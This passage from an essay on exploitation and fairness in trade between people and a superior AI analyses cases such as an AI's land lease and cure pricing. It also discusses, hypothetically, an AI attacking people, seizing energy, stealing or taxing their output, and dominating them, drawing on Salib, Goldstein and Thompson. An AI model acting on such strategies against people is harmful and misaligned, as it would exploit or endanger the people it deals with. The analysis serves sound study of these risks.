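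In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives people between 40% and 60%. If the AI would instead win 99 times out of 100, people could expect only 0.8% from war, and the peaceful divisions both sides prefer would give people between 0.8% and 20.8%. If the AI could also fight so precisely that the war destroyed only 1% of resources, both sides would still prefer some peaceful divisions to war, but these would give people only about 1% to 2%.

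Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument eventually fails for far stronger systems, since such an AI "may simply not need anything from humans" and may face no risk in attacking them. They think this would take extraordinary power. The AI would have to win before people could respond in any way, including by destroying the resources it wanted, or have so much time, computing power and energy that it gained nothing by delegating work. People could delay that point by strengthening their defences. For instance, a system that could cripple advanced chip production might hurt the AI much more than it hurt people.

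The resources an AI lacks may matter as much as how powerful it is. If chips are scarce but energy is plentiful, it can feed and house human workers while giving up little that it values. If energy is scarce, keeping people alive uses energy the AI needs, and Salib and Goldstein expect it to seize the power supply. An AI that trades only for land or materials has less reason to keep the peace once it has them. In their account, long-run peace therefore depends on human labour remaining valuable.

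*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is more pessimistic about negotiating with a much stronger party. It suggests that AI may be more like an invasive species than a predator, which would starve if it wiped out its prey, because developers design AI to do the things people do. It adds that large imbalances of power between human groups have generally ended badly for the weaker side. Salib and Goldstein cite more encouraging evidence, such as the finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. But those communities needed each other's goods and could hurt each other, so the finding is weak evidence about an AI that could do without people.

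### Peace on bad terms

In the contract game, each sale adds 4 units of value, and Salib and Goldstein divide them equally. Suppose instead that the AI takes 3.99 of the 4 and people get 0.01. The AI then has 4.99 after each sale, so trade becomes worth more to it than a successful attack after 1,003 sales instead of 1,667. The unequal split gives the AI a stronger reason to keep trading.

People have 1.01 after each sale, so they need 4,951 sales to do better than they would from a successful attack. But they would have had 1 without trading, so each sale adds only 0.01. If we count only that gain, they need 500,001 sales.

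So a very unequal split could lead people to attack. If they still had a good chance of winning, they might prefer to shut the AI down rather than wait for half a million tiny gains, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to strike first. But if people had no real chance of winning, they would do better to accept the 0.01 than to attack. The AI only has to give people enough to make attacking unattractive, and that amount falls as the AI grows stronger. Trade could therefore keep the peace even on terms as unequal as those of the lease.

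### Trade and restrained theft

Henry Thompson considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI must buy it or steal it. He sets out four cases, removing protections as he goes.

In the first case, a government can still punish the AI. The threat works if punishment would hurt the AI enough to deter it and people would carry it out. Suppose a theft would cost people $8 million. If punishing the AI costs $3 million, they would punish it, so the AI buys the zinc. If punishment costs $12 million, they would let the theft go, and the AI, knowing this, steals. The lease belongs with this case, since the AI pays rent for land it cannot profitably seize.

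In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move some of their production to areas where rival AIs take less. Suppose the local AI can take 7 units of zinc every year without driving people away, or take 10 this year and only 4 in each later year because people have moved. It prefers to take 7 if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. Thompson calls this a "market for theft" and assumes that the AI never buys zinc because skimming is more profitable. As in the auction for the town's land, rivalry between AIs helps people, but here it does so by limiting what each AI takes rather than by raising what the AIs pay.

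In the third case, people cannot escape a single dominant AI. The AI still has a reason not to take everything, because people would then have little reason to produce more. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. With the same numbers as before, a patient AI takes 7 units a year and leaves people enough to keep working. Thompson calls this taxation, but also "a kind of theft", since people get nothing in return. So the patience that helps an AI hold out for a low rent also makes it less likely to ruin the people it steals from. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, where a patient AI would feed its slaves, educate them and give them medical care if that increased what it could extract from them.

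In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything and no interest in what people produce later. Thompson adapts Peter Leeson's model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, so there is little to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance, and people then produce the zinc they owe, because otherwise it would take what little they have. Suppose a purchase is worth 6 to the AI and leaving people alone is worth 4. The AI will pay in advance if it values zinc delivered later at least two thirds as much as zinc delivered now. If it is less patient, it leaves people alone, and they remain poor.

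| What restrains the AI | What it does | What happens if the restraint fails | Trade or theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment people are willing to impose | Buys the zinc | It steals the zinc | Trade |
| Rival AIs that people can move to | Skims some of the zinc each year | It steals the zinc and people leave | Restrained theft |
| Its lasting interest in human output | Taxes people each year | It steals the zinc and output falls | Restrained theft |
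| The zinc does not exist yet | Pays in advance | It leaves people alone, at subsistence | Trade |

Only the cases of trade can involve mutually advantageous exploitation. Skimming and taxation leave people better off than total theft would, but worse off than if the AI had left them alone, and people never agreed to either. Payment in advance is trade, but unlike the lease, it involves force. People produce only enough to subsist because the AI would steal anything more, so the threat of theft makes their outside option poor.

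Thompson says that human welfare "progressively worsens" from case to case, but his payoffs do not quite support this. People do worse under skimming than under trade backed by sanctions, but in the last case a sufficiently patient AI gives them the same payoff as in the first case, which is the highest in the model. The number of protections they have left declines more steadily.

People's high payoff in the last case also depends on the price, which Thompson assumes rather than derives. If the AI could make a final offer, it would pay them only slightly more than they needed to prefer the deal to subsistence. They would still gain by accepting, but they could easily be poorer than if they could produce as much as they liked without fear of theft.

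All four cases assume that the AI wants something people produce. Thompson suggests that even a self-sufficient AI might accept payment to stop harming people, for instance by polluting less. But an AI with no use for anything people own or make would have no reason to accept their payment.

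## Judging whether the division is fair

The rent for the town's land could settle almost anywhere between $1 million and $1 billion a year. We can explain why the town got only $1.1 million without knowing whether it should have got more. To judge that, we need a standard of fairness, and philosophers disagree about whether it should depend on how much each side gains, what the weaker side needs, what the rent would have been in a competitive market, or what happened before the two sides met.

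### Equal shares

The simplest idea is that a fair exchange is an equal one, but it is hard to say what should be equal. It could be the gains, with each side taking half of the surplus. In 1852 the American writer Stephen Pearl Andrews argued that each side should give as much labour as it receives, but this rule cannot settle the terms of the lease, because nobody's labour made the land. The things exchanged cannot have equal value either, since people trade only because they value them differently.

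Kuyumcuoğlu (2023), in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge in Sweatshop Labor*, discusses a version of this rule from Sollars and Englander, who count any departure from an even split as exploitation. They admit they chose the even split mainly because it is easy to explain. Under their rule, the AI should pay $500.5 million a year for the lease and charge $100,005 for the cure. At the actual prices, it takes 99.99% of the surplus from the lease and 75% from the cure.

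Surprisingly, the rule implies that a higher wage can be exploitative when a lower one is not. Suppose an hour's work is worth $10 to a large company, and its workers would accept $2. An even split would be a wage of $6, so the company exploits them if it pays $3. A struggling workshop that gets only $3 of value from the same hour can pay $2.50 and exploit nobody. This is defensible because the large company keeps $7 an hour that it could share, while the workshop has almost nothing to share. A superior AI would usually be in the large company's position.

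The cure is harder to judge. The 75% figure is based on measuring the patient's gain by what she can pay. If she values her life at $10 million, she gains $9.85 million by buying the treatment for $150,000, while the AI gains only $149,990. She gets 98.5% of the surplus, so by this standard she seems to be exploiting the AI. An even split would require a price of about $5 million. She doesn't have that much, but taking her last $50,000 as well would bring the AI slightly closer to an even split.

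A defender of equal shares can reply that only money the patient could pay should count, but then the fair price depends on her savings. A patient with $20,000 should pay $10,005, while a patient with $10 million should pay about $5 million for the same treatment, and would exploit the AI by paying only $150,000. It may well be fair to charge the rich more, but if so, it is because poor people need their money more, which an equal division of the surplus doesn't take into account.

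Richard Arneson builds this concern into his standard. As Kuyumcuoğlu explains it, Arneson judges a division by the well-being it produces. A gain counts for more if it does a person more good, if her life would otherwise go worse, and if she deserves more. Unless the AI's owners were badly off, this would lower the price of the cure to nearly $10 and raise the rent for a poor town's land towards $1 billion. Vrousalis objects to the role of desert, using the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. If the grasshopper idled all summer and deserves nothing, Arneson has no grounds to object when the ant charges her an enormous price for food in winter. He might also have no grounds to object if the AI charged an enormous price for the cure to a patient who had ruined her own health.

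### Basic needs

Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder start instead from what the weaker side lacks. They argue that when we deal with someone whose basic needs are unmet, respect for her requires us to treat those needs as a reason to help, and that we exploit her if we profit from the trade and leave those needs unmet. For a single purchase, Sample requires only that people take the other person's needs into account. In a lasting relationship such as employment, the employer has to pay enough to live on if it can.

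By this standard, an AI that buys all of the designer's work exploits her if it pays 2.1 reports per design, because she needs at least 2.5 to live on. But suppose her cost of living has risen so much that no mutually beneficial price would support her. Sample accepts that a trade is not exploitative when the stronger side has considered the weaker side's needs and no mutually advantageous terms could meet them. The AI could then pay 10 reports per design without exploiting her, even though she would still go hungry.

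A comfortable town has no unmet needs, so by this standard it has no complaint about getting 0.01% of the surplus. If its people were short of food, it would have a strong complaint, because the lease runs year after year and the AI could easily afford to pay each household more than an extra $20. In the cure example, the treatment meets the patient's most urgent need, so the AI charges too much only if she can't live on the $50,000 she has left.

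A serious weakness of the standard is that it gives the comfortable town no basis for complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one rich person buying another's yacht at an unfairly low price. Neither of them lacks anything, but the seller can still complain. Conversely, two very poor people can trade fairly even though neither can meet the other's needs. Exploitation seems to matter less morally when both people are rich, but the price of the yacht is still unfair.

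It is also unclear why the trading partner should be the one to ensure that a person has enough to live on. Wertheimer doubts that a customer takes on this responsibility by dealing briefly with a bank teller. Sample replies that choosing to deal with a person creates special duties to her. This is hard to believe about such a brief exchange, but easier to believe about a buyer who takes nearly everything a person sells. If a few AI systems bought most human work, buyers of that kind would be normal, and Wertheimer's objection would be much weaker.

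People could also take advantage of the duty. If a town that gambled away its savings became entitled to a higher rent, it would have less reason to be careful. A defender can limit the duty to needs that people did not bring on themselves, but careless people would then have no protection, whatever the price.

### What rational bargainers would agree to

Nash's solution, the price at which the product of the two sides' gains is largest, can also serve as a rule of fairness. The political philosopher Brian Barry argued for it by imagining that the two sides hire an arbitrator. Each side would reject an arbitrator likely to give it less than it could get by bargaining directly, so an arbitrator acceptable to both would have to set prices close to Nash's solution.

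If both sides value their gains in proportion to money, the rule gives the same prices as equal shares. But for a poor town that is anxious to keep the deal, the rent could fall to $334 million. This makes sense as a prediction, but it seems backwards as a standard of fairness, because the neediest towns get the smallest shares. The result is worse for the cure. If the patient values her life at $10 million, the product of the gains keeps rising until the price reaches $200,000, which is everything she has, so that is the fair price under the rule.

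Nash's solution also takes the starting point as given, however it came about. If thieves burgle a tourist's hotel room and leave her only her phone, she may need cash at once and accept $100 for it, though she could sell it for $1,000 if she had time. If the only buyer she can find would pay up to $200, Nash's solution gives a price of $150, as though it did not matter why she was desperate. The same problem arises with threats. If the AI could seize the town's land, the solution would cut the rent the town receives to $10 million, but being able to steal the land hardly entitles the AI to lower rent.

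One reply is to correct the starting point before dividing the gains. Ferguson (2013) takes roughly this approach in *The Paradox of Exploitation*, arguing that a trade is exploitative if a past violation of someone's property rights has weakened her bargaining position and the other side knowingly gains from this. The tourist would then have a complaint against a buyer who knew about the burglary. But the judgment of fairness now depends mostly on a theory of property rights, and the bargaining solution only divides what is left.

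### The price a competitive market would set

Someone who wants to know whether a price is fair might ask what other sellers charge. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas seems to have identified the just price with the prevailing market price, and thought it unjust to charge more through fraud or a temporary monopoly. Locke took a similar view in his essay *Venditio*, where the just price is the market price at the place of sale.

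Locke imagined two ships carrying corn, one to Ostend, where conditions are normal, and one to Dunkirk, which is close to famine. The merchant may charge much more in Dunkirk, as long as the buyers can afford it. If he sold cheaply there, speculators would probably buy the corn and resell it at the higher price, so the hungry would be no better off. Merchants would also soon stop trading if they could not charge high prices in good markets to cover their losses in bad ones. The man who asks 5,000 pounds for an anchor worth 100 pounds has no such excuse, since his only reason for the price is that this captain's ship is in distress.

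Locke allows a price to rise because of a scarcity that affects everyone, but not because of one customer's distress. Under his test, then, it matters how the AI set the price of the cure at $150,000. If it looked up the patient's savings and asked for three quarters of them, it did what the seller of the anchor did. A superior AI would probably be very good at this, since it could estimate the most each customer would pay. But if it charges every patient $150,000, she has no complaint under Locke's test, because no one else pays less. This is true even though the AI is the only seller and chose the price itself.

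*John Locke on Just Price* (2024) argues that Locke's examples do not amount to a coherent doctrine, and that a better one can be found in his side remark that charity sometimes takes priority over the ordinary rules of trade. *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange* (Guzmán and Munger 2013) holds that the danger itself coerces a person who must trade or die of thirst or hunger, even if nobody threatens her. On this view, the patient does not buy the cure voluntarily. But neither does a patient who needs surgery to survive, even when the surgeon's fee is reasonable and nobody exploits her, so we still need to know what makes a fee reasonable.

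Wertheimer judges the division against the fair market price, the price a competitive market would set without special pressure or unequal information. Richard's *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* explains this with Wertheimer's example of a motorist stranded in a snowstorm. The motorist would pay up to 100 denarii for a tow, and a passing rescuer would do it for as little as 50. If she has no rivals, she can charge him 100. If a second rescuer arrives who would also accept 50, and the two don't collude, the price falls to 50. The motorist is as desperate as before, but neither rescuer can charge him extra for it. According to Wertheimer, a rescuer without rivals should also charge 50, because that is what she could charge if she had a rival.

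To apply this to the lease, we have to decide how many rival AIs and rival towns to imagine. Rival AIs could push the rent above $900 million, while rival towns would push it down to about $1 million, and both markets are competitive. Sample raises the same problem about sweatshops, where the competitive wage is low if there are many more workers than employers. Kuyumcuoğlu considers whether Wertheimer's theory could specify an ideal ratio of employers to workers, and finds no good way to choose one. Using the ratio found in a real place assumes that wages there are already fair. Using the ratio at which workers can meet their needs turns the theory into one that judges wages by need.

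It is also unclear what a competitive price means for the cure, since no human could supply it. If a hospital used to treat the disease for $20,000, we may be able to compare the cure's price with that, but if the disease had no treatment before, there is no such price. Kuyumcuoğlu doubts that a competitive price makes sense for rare goods at all. In his example, a shopkeeper hears that a collector needs one last piece of porcelain and raises its price. The collector seems to pay too much, but if many shops sold the piece, it would no longer be a rarity worth collecting. The cure is less puzzling, because we can easily imagine a second AI with the same knowledge undercutting the first until the price was close to $10.

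That price leaves out the cost of finding the cure. Suppose the research cost $1 billion. An AI that expected to sell the treatment at $10 would have no financial reason to look for it. If 100,000 patients buy the treatment, a price of $10,010 covers all the costs. If only 6,667 buy it, the price has to be about $150,000. The price in our example could therefore be fair for a rare disease and 15 times too high for a common one. To tell which, we would need to know the AI's research costs, and perhaps only the AI would know them.

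Requiring equal information could also discourage research. Suppose the AI wants the town's land because its research has found a new use for a mineral there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people may fairly profit from what they know, as universities do. If the AI had to share its findings with every seller before buying anything, it would have less reason to do the research. But we may tolerate well-informed buyers partly because different people have the advantage in different trades, while a superior AI would know more than the other side in nearly every trade.

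Richard's own criticism is about why a competitive price should be fair. On his reading of Wertheimer, it is fair because no better price is available. If employers could afford to pay more, workers would get the higher wage from a rival firm. Economists call such an outcome Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. Richard argues that this defence fails under standard economic theory, because a fairer wage can exist even when a labour market is in equilibrium. Workers don't get it because finding and making deals is costly. Austrian economists have a different theory, in which prices are always adjusting. Richard thinks this theory saves Wertheimer's account but leaves Wertheimer with no objection to the low wages paid by an employer with no competitors, which is an obvious case of exploitation. He concludes that inefficiency cannot be what makes exploitation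 wrong.

The lease supports Richard's conclusion. A rent of $1.1 million is Pareto efficient, because any higher rent would leave the AI worse off, and the greedy rescuer's price of 100 denarii is efficient too. Wertheimer's defenders can reply that a competitive price is fair for another reason, which is that neither side can profit from the other's special vulnerability. This reply seems closer to Wertheimer's own words, and it explains what is wrong with the prices of the anchor and the tow. It does not help the town much, because the town is not in distress and its only bad luck is having a single bidder.

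### Past injustice

It may also matter why a person is in a weak bargaining position. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and that isn't unfair. Charging her more seems less fair if somebody stole her lunch.

Hillel Steiner, a left-libertarian philosopher, thinks the only test of exploitation is whether one person gains more from a trade, and the other less, than they would have if nobody had committed an earlier injustice. Ferguson illustrates this with a car auction. One bidder would pay up to $1,000 and another up to $800, but a thief has taken the first bidder's wallet, so the second gets the car for $600. Without the theft, it would have sold for at least $810. On Steiner's account, the second bidder exploits the seller, even though he had nothing to do with the theft.

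Suppose another AI would have paid the town $900 million, but someone unlawfully kept it out of the bidding. The AI that then rents the land for $1.1 million exploits the town. If no other AI wanted the land, the same rent is not exploitative, however small the town's share. Likewise, charging $150,000 for the cure is exploitative if someone used fraud to close the hospital that charged $20,000, but acceptable if the patient fell ill through bad luck and nobody else had ever been able to treat her.

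Ferguson points out that without the injustice there might have been no trade to compare with. He describes a woman who lives on $100,000 a year from an investment and would take a job only if it paid more than $40,000. After someone steals the investment, she has to accept $20,000 from an employer who usually pays $30,000 and knows she is desperate. Without the theft, she would not have worked for him at all. Ferguson therefore compares how well she does, by her own preferences, with and without the theft, rather than comparing two trades. This test would also cover an illustrator who loses her income when a company unlawfully copies her work, and who then takes a job correcting that company's AI system.

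Zwolinski has defended price gouging against the usual complaints, but he thinks a price can be exploitative even when no past injustice led to it. He imagines a traveller stranded in the desert through her own poor planning, and a rescuer who demands everything she owns. Nobody wronged her beforehand, so the fault must lie in the terms. He also thinks people can profit from an injustice without exploiting anyone, as when a builder charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down.

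Defenders of the historical view can widen the idea of injustice to include failing to help someone in danger. This would cover the cure, if a seller who can save a life for $10 has a duty to do so. It works less well for the traveller, who brought the danger on herself. Alternatively, they can accept that the rescuer does not exploit her, and argue that rescuing careless people cheaply would encourage carelessness. A middle position, based on Serena Olsaretti's work on responsibility, is that her carelessness justifies charging her more, but only up to a limit. This seems the most plausible of the three, but defenders who adopt it accept what Zwolinski's example was meant to establish, that a limit applies even when nobody has been unjust.

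### Is the knowledge behind AI a common asset?

John Roemer looks at who owns what in a society, and asks whether a group would do better by withdrawing from it with a specified share of its assets. In his theory, the rest of society exploits a group if four conditions hold:

1. The group would be better off if it withdrew with that share.
2. The rest of society would then be worse off.
3. The rest of society dominates the group.
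4. The rest of society would also be worse off if it withdrew with what it owns now.

Roemer defines the share differently for three kinds of exploitation. In feudal exploitation, serfs would do better by leaving with their own land and labour. In capitalist exploitation, workers would do better by leaving with an equal share of the property that can change hands, such as factories. In socialist exploitation, the share also includes skills and talents.

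Suppose an AI-dominated economy produces 1,000 units a year. People receive 10 units, and the AI systems and their owners receive 990. If the two sides stopped trading, people would produce 8 units for themselves and the AI side would produce 989.

| What people leave with | What people would have | What the AI side would have | Are people better off leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own labour and property | 8 | 989 | No |
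| The same, plus copies of all human knowledge | 8 | 989 | No |
| The same, and AI systems lose all they learned from people | 8 | Almost nothing | No |
| Their own labour and property, plus half the AI systems | About 500 | About 495 | Yes |

Knowledge is an unusual asset to withdraw with because both sides can keep it. If people took a copy of every book and left the AI side with copies too, neither side would be richer or poorer than after an ordinary separation. Even if the AI systems had to forget everything they learned from human work, people would still produce only 8 units, because they already have the knowledge. They would do better by leaving only if their claim to the knowledge also entitled them to part of what companies built with it.

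Many people believe that the public deserves a share of the returns from AI because its work helped build it. The US senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that AI is built on "our collective intelligence", including books, songs, journalism, computer code and scientific research from many generations. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, which argues for a basic income for everyone, adds that most people who produced this material never consented to its use and will not share in the returns. Schneier on Security's *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Work Without Our Data* compares the data to Alaska's oil, which pays every Alaskan a dividend each year.

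AI companies might owe a debt to the people who supplied their data, or to humanity as a whole. On the first view, they owe nothing to someone who never published anything. Creative Commons, the organisation behind a widely used set of free copyright licences, puts contributors first and wants the communities that create and maintain the data to set the rules for its use. On the second view, human knowledge is a common inheritance, and everyone has an equal claim to it, including a newborn child. Justifying a share in AI companies for the whole public requires the second view.

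Whether knowledge can be common property depends on a theory of property. Ferguson contrasts two theories of natural resources. Robert Nozick held that nobody owns them at first, and that a person may take them if she leaves others no worse off or compensates them. Steiner holds that everyone owns them, so whoever takes them must pay the others their market value. If we extend Nozick's rule to knowledge, AI companies owe very little for learning from books, because everyone else can still use the books. They would owe nothing even to a translator who lost her customers to the AI, because Nozick does not count losses from competition. They could owe far more under Steiner's rule. Books are not natural resources, but Steiner also thinks the dead have no right to pass on property, so one could argue that the work of past generations now belongs to everyone.

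The best argument against humanity having a common claim to a share of AI's earnings is that people also learn from this inheritance, and nobody thinks they owe a share of their earnings for it. A doctor who trained on two centuries of medical research does not owe humanity half her income. One could reply that she is an heir herself, and that her training does not enable her to replace everyone she learned from. The second point has some force, but it concerns AI's effect on people's livelihoods and would hold even if nobody owned the knowledge.

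The size of the share is uncertain too. AI systems also depend on chips, energy and engineering, and half seems too round a number to be a careful estimate. Vincent proposes taxing AI companies for using shared data, with a presumption that more capable systems rely more on that data unless a company can trace its system's abilities to data it licensed. This may be a practical way to collect a tax, but it assumes the link between capability and shared data instead of measuring it.

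Even if humanity owns half of what AI produces, the rent in the lease might not change. The AI gains $998.9 million a year from the lease, and half of that is about 6 cents for each of eight billion people. If the town has 12,500 residents, they would receive about $780 in total. With 100,000 equally profitable leases, every person would receive about $6,200 a year, even if each town's rent stayed as low as before.

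Under Roemer's fourth condition, strangely, the AI side would no longer exploit people if it stopped needing them altogether, even if they were poorer than before. In the example, it gains 1 unit from trading with people, so it would lose that unit by withdrawing with what it owns. If it didn't need them, it would lose nothing by withdrawing, and the condition would not be met. Anyone who objects to this result has to object to the distribution of property itself.

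### Where the standards agree

| Standard | The lease at $1.1 million | The cure at $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Unfair; the rent should be $500.5 million | Unfair if only her savings count; too cheap if she values her life at $10 million |
| Basic needs | No objection if the town is comfortable | No objection if she can live on $50,000 |
| Nash's solution | Unfair; the rent should be $334 million to $500.5 million | As for equal shares; it could justify taking all her savings |
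| Fair market price | Unfair if we imagine rival AIs; fair if we imagine rival towns | Unfair unless research costs were very high for each patient |
| Steiner's past injustice | Fair unless someone's wrongdoing lowered the rent | Fair unless someone's wrongdoing raised the price |
| Roemer's withdrawal test | Does not settle the rent; people have a claim on AI profits if knowledge is a common asset | Does not settle the price; the same claim applies |

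A trade is not fair by any of these standards merely because both sides agreed to it and gained. Apart from Roemer's test, which does not settle single prices, the standards also lead to the same verdict on some versions of the lease. For example, if the town is too poor to feed its people, and the rent is $1.1 million only because someone unlawfully kept rival AIs from bidding, the rent is unfair by every standard in the table except Roemer's.

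But these standards do not all give the same fair rent. If a rival AI would pay $900 million, the fair market price gives the town 90% of the surplus, while equal shares would give it half. The original lease is the hardest to condemn because the town is comfortable and there is no history of wrongdoing. If no other AI wants the land, a critic has to rely on equal shares or Nash's solution, or explain why the town should get a competitive price when there are no competing bidders.

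## Whether an AI can be an exploiter

Even if $1.1 million is an unfair rent, the AI may not be exploiting the town, because unfair prices are very common. Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, gives the example of his bus ticket, which costs $5 whatever the weather. Suppose each trip costs the company $1, and he would pay at most $7 on a fine day and $15 in the rain. If a fair price splits the gains equally, it is $4 on fine days and $8 on wet ones, so he pays too much when it is fine and too little when it rains. In practice, neither side knows the other's figures, so neither can tell who is gaining unfairly. If every unfair deal were exploitation, almost everyone would be an exploiter, and we would often not know whom to blame.

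Most philosophers think that an exploiter must benefit. Ferguson adds a condition about what the exploiter believes, and Vrousalis requires power over the other side rather than unfairness. These philosophers had human exploiters in mind, and an AI might not meet some of their conditions because of the kind of thing it is.

### Gaining without feeling

Vrousalis thinks that without the benefit condition, we could not distinguish exploiting someone from merely trying to. If a man offers to save a drowning child for a million dollars and then immediately withdraws the offer, he has behaved exploitatively but has not exploited anyone. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who profits unfairly from a deal still exploits the other side even if unexpected costs later wipe out the profit. The entry leaves open the harder case of a sweatshop owner who drives his workers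 ruthlessly to make a product that turns out to be worthless.

It is less clear what it would mean for an AI that feels nothing to benefit. Ehring (2025), in *Must Exploiters Objectively Benefit from Exploitation?*, distinguishes two senses of benefit. A person benefits subjectively from a deal if it helps satisfy a goal or desire he actually has. He benefits objectively only if it promotes his real interests, which only some philosophers limit to states of mind. Ehring argues that exploitation does not require the exploiter to benefit objectively.

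An AI that wants the land and gets it through the lease benefits in the subjective sense. But if an exploiter must benefit objectively, and all real interests are states of mind, an AI without feelings could never exploit anyone, however little rent it paid.

There is a good reason to side with Ehring. Suppose the man in the desert spends the hiker's $1,000 on a drug that is destroying his health. He would have been better off without the money, but he still exploited her. An opponent could reply that the man at least has a life that can go well or badly, and that having a goal isn't enough to benefit, since a thermostat has a goal of sorts and nobody thinks it benefits from a warm room. But a superior AI, unlike a thermostat, compares offers, makes plans and holds out for better terms. That seems enough for it to take advantage of someone. It may not be enough to give anyone else a reason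 to care whether it succeeds, which matters when we ask what share the AI should have.

An AI's goal might be to make money for its owner. Malmqvist and Szigeti discuss Wertheimer's example of a lawyer who advises her client to refuse a generous settlement because she hopes to win a new legal rule that would help many other people. If she succeeds, they count this as a benefit to her because she has achieved her own aim, even though others receive most of the advantage. By the same reasoning, the AI can benefit in the subjective sense from making its owner money, even if it keeps none of it.

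### Knowing that the terms are wrong

Ferguson holds that one person exploits another if he gains unfairly from her and either believes that his gains wrong her or is culpably unaware that they do. Ferguson reaches this definition by trying stricter conditions and finding exceptions to them.

An exploiter doesn't have to intend the unfairness. Suppose a company opens a shop in a region for strategic reasons and foresees that it will be able to pay the staff an unfair wage. The company is to blame for underpaying them even though saving money on wages isn't its aim. An exploiter also doesn't have to know that the deal is unfair. Ferguson imagines a seller who thinks it is unfair to charge an odd number of dollars on a Tuesday, and who sells someone an apple for $151 on a Tuesday anyway. The price is in fact unfair, and the seller seems blameworthy for charging it, even though his reason for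 believing it unfair is too bad for the belief to count as knowledge.

For Ferguson, an exploiter doesn't have to believe that the deal is unfair. An employer might think that exploitation consists only of domination, believe that he dominates his worker, and wrongly think that her wages are fair. He still believes that he wrongs her by profiting from her, and Ferguson thinks that is enough. Some slaveholders may not have believed that they were wronging anyone, because they accepted false ideas about race. They should have known better, so Ferguson also counts people as exploiters if they are to blame for their ignorance.

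Steiner (2017), in *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice*, had already argued that exploitation need not be intentional, because it is a form of injustice. Ferguson agrees about intention, but he requires a guilty belief, and Steiner's test of past injustice does not. By Steiner's test, the bidder who got the car cheaply because of a theft is an exploiter even if he never hears of the theft. On Ferguson's account, that bidder may have gained unfairly, but he has not exploited anyone.

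The disagreement may not matter much to the town, which gets the same low rent whatever the AI believes. It matters more for deciding whether to blame the AI. A superior AI would know enough about human ideas of fairness to predict that many people would object to a rent of $1.1 million, but it could predict the objection without accepting it. If the AI accepts that it owes the town better terms and ignores this, it satisfies Ferguson's condition as clearly as any person could. If it has no moral beliefs and cannot form any, it is hard to see how its ignorance could be culpable.

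An AI with sincere but mistaken moral beliefs falls between these cases. Ferguson considers a slaveholder who has doubts and studies the question, but finds only books that defend slavery. Ferguson accepts that this slaveholder, if he really is blameless, does not exploit his slaves, although he still treats them unfairly and commits the other wrongs of slavery. Ferguson thinks such people must have been extremely rare. Similar cases might be less rare among AI systems, because a firm could train a system to believe that every voluntary deal is fair. The firm would still be to blame, even if the system were not. Ferguson also points out that people who stay ignorant to avoid blame are usually culpable for their ignorance. A firm therefore can't escape the charge of exploitation by letting an AI set its prices and never asking how it does so.

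### Power over the other side

In *How exploiters dominate*, Vrousalis (2019) calls exploitation "a dividend of servitude", meaning a benefit that powerful people extract by turning vulnerable people into their servants. On this view, a trade can be exploitative even at a fair price, and an unfair price is exploitative only if it leaves the other person at the exploiter's mercy.

For Vrousalis, one person dominates another when he gets her to act because of his power over her. Good doctors and parents have power over their patients and children but don't dominate them, because they help them act for reasons of their own, such as their health. An AI could dominate people without feeling anything. Vrousalis also describes exploitation as objective, because it depends on how the two sides are related and not on what is in their minds. However, he connects domination with treating people in ways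 we would have reason to be ashamed to justify to them, and it is not obvious what this would mean for a system that cannot feel shame.

Richard Arneson objects that it is hard to see what is wrong with profiting from someone's vulnerability if the terms are fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who sells a sandwich to a hungry customer. He profits from her hunger but does nothing wrong unless the price is unfair. Vrousalis discusses similar cases, in which a surgeon profits from a patient's bad liver and a gardener from an untidy patio, and answers that neither turns the customer into a servant. The same is true of the sandwich seller.

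The answer is less convincing when the customer really is in the seller's power. Ferguson changes the case of the person trapped in a pit so that the passer-by asks only a fair price for helping her out. She depends on him completely, and he gains from the deal, but it no longer looks like exploitation. If only power mattered, lowering the price should not have made this difference.

Vrousalis's view seems more plausible when the relationship lasts. Suppose the cure were a monthly injection at $10 a dose, and the AI also paid the patient the usual rate to run errands. She does whatever it asks, at any hour, because she fears it will stop the injections. Each price is fair, but she is clearly in a bad position. It is probably best to call this domination, which is already a serious wrong, and to keep the word "exploitation" for taking unfair advantage. Arneson could also argue that the terms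 as a whole are unfair, because no fair contract would require her to be available at all hours.

In the lease, the AI does not dominate the town, because the town can refuse and go on earning $1 million a year. Nobody in the town works for the AI either, and Vrousalis's earlier definition of economic exploitation requires the exploiter to take the fruits of someone's labour. So the lease does not seem to be exploitation on his view, however low the rent.

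Yet Vrousalis finds John Roemer's verdict on a similar case plausible. Two people each own land that gives them a decent living without any work. One owner's land would produce far more if somebody worked on it, so he hires the other, pays her slightly more than she already had, and keeps the rest without working himself. Roemer considers this exploitative although she has a perfectly good alternative. Vrousalis uses the case to show that exploitation doesn't require force. But the case is also a problem for the domination view, and easier to explain by unfairness, because it is unclear what power the landowner has over someone who can comfortably refuse him.

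### Owners and shareholders

When a firm owns the AI, both may be exploiters. Malmqvist and Szigeti point out that someone who acts at another's request may still be acting for herself. If the firm asks only for land and leaves the AI to decide how hard to bargain, the AI may share the responsibility, provided it can be responsible for anything.

The owners and shareholders may be responsible to different degrees. Malmqvist and Szigeti return to the man who underpays his migrant housekeeper and imagine he has a son. In one version, the son lives elsewhere, receives some of the savings as an unexpected present, and doesn't know where the money came from. In another, he keeps demanding money and tells his father to cut his household costs, no matter how. In a third, he lives at home, finds the housekeeper, interprets between her and his father, enjoys her cooking, and tries to keep the arrangement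 going.

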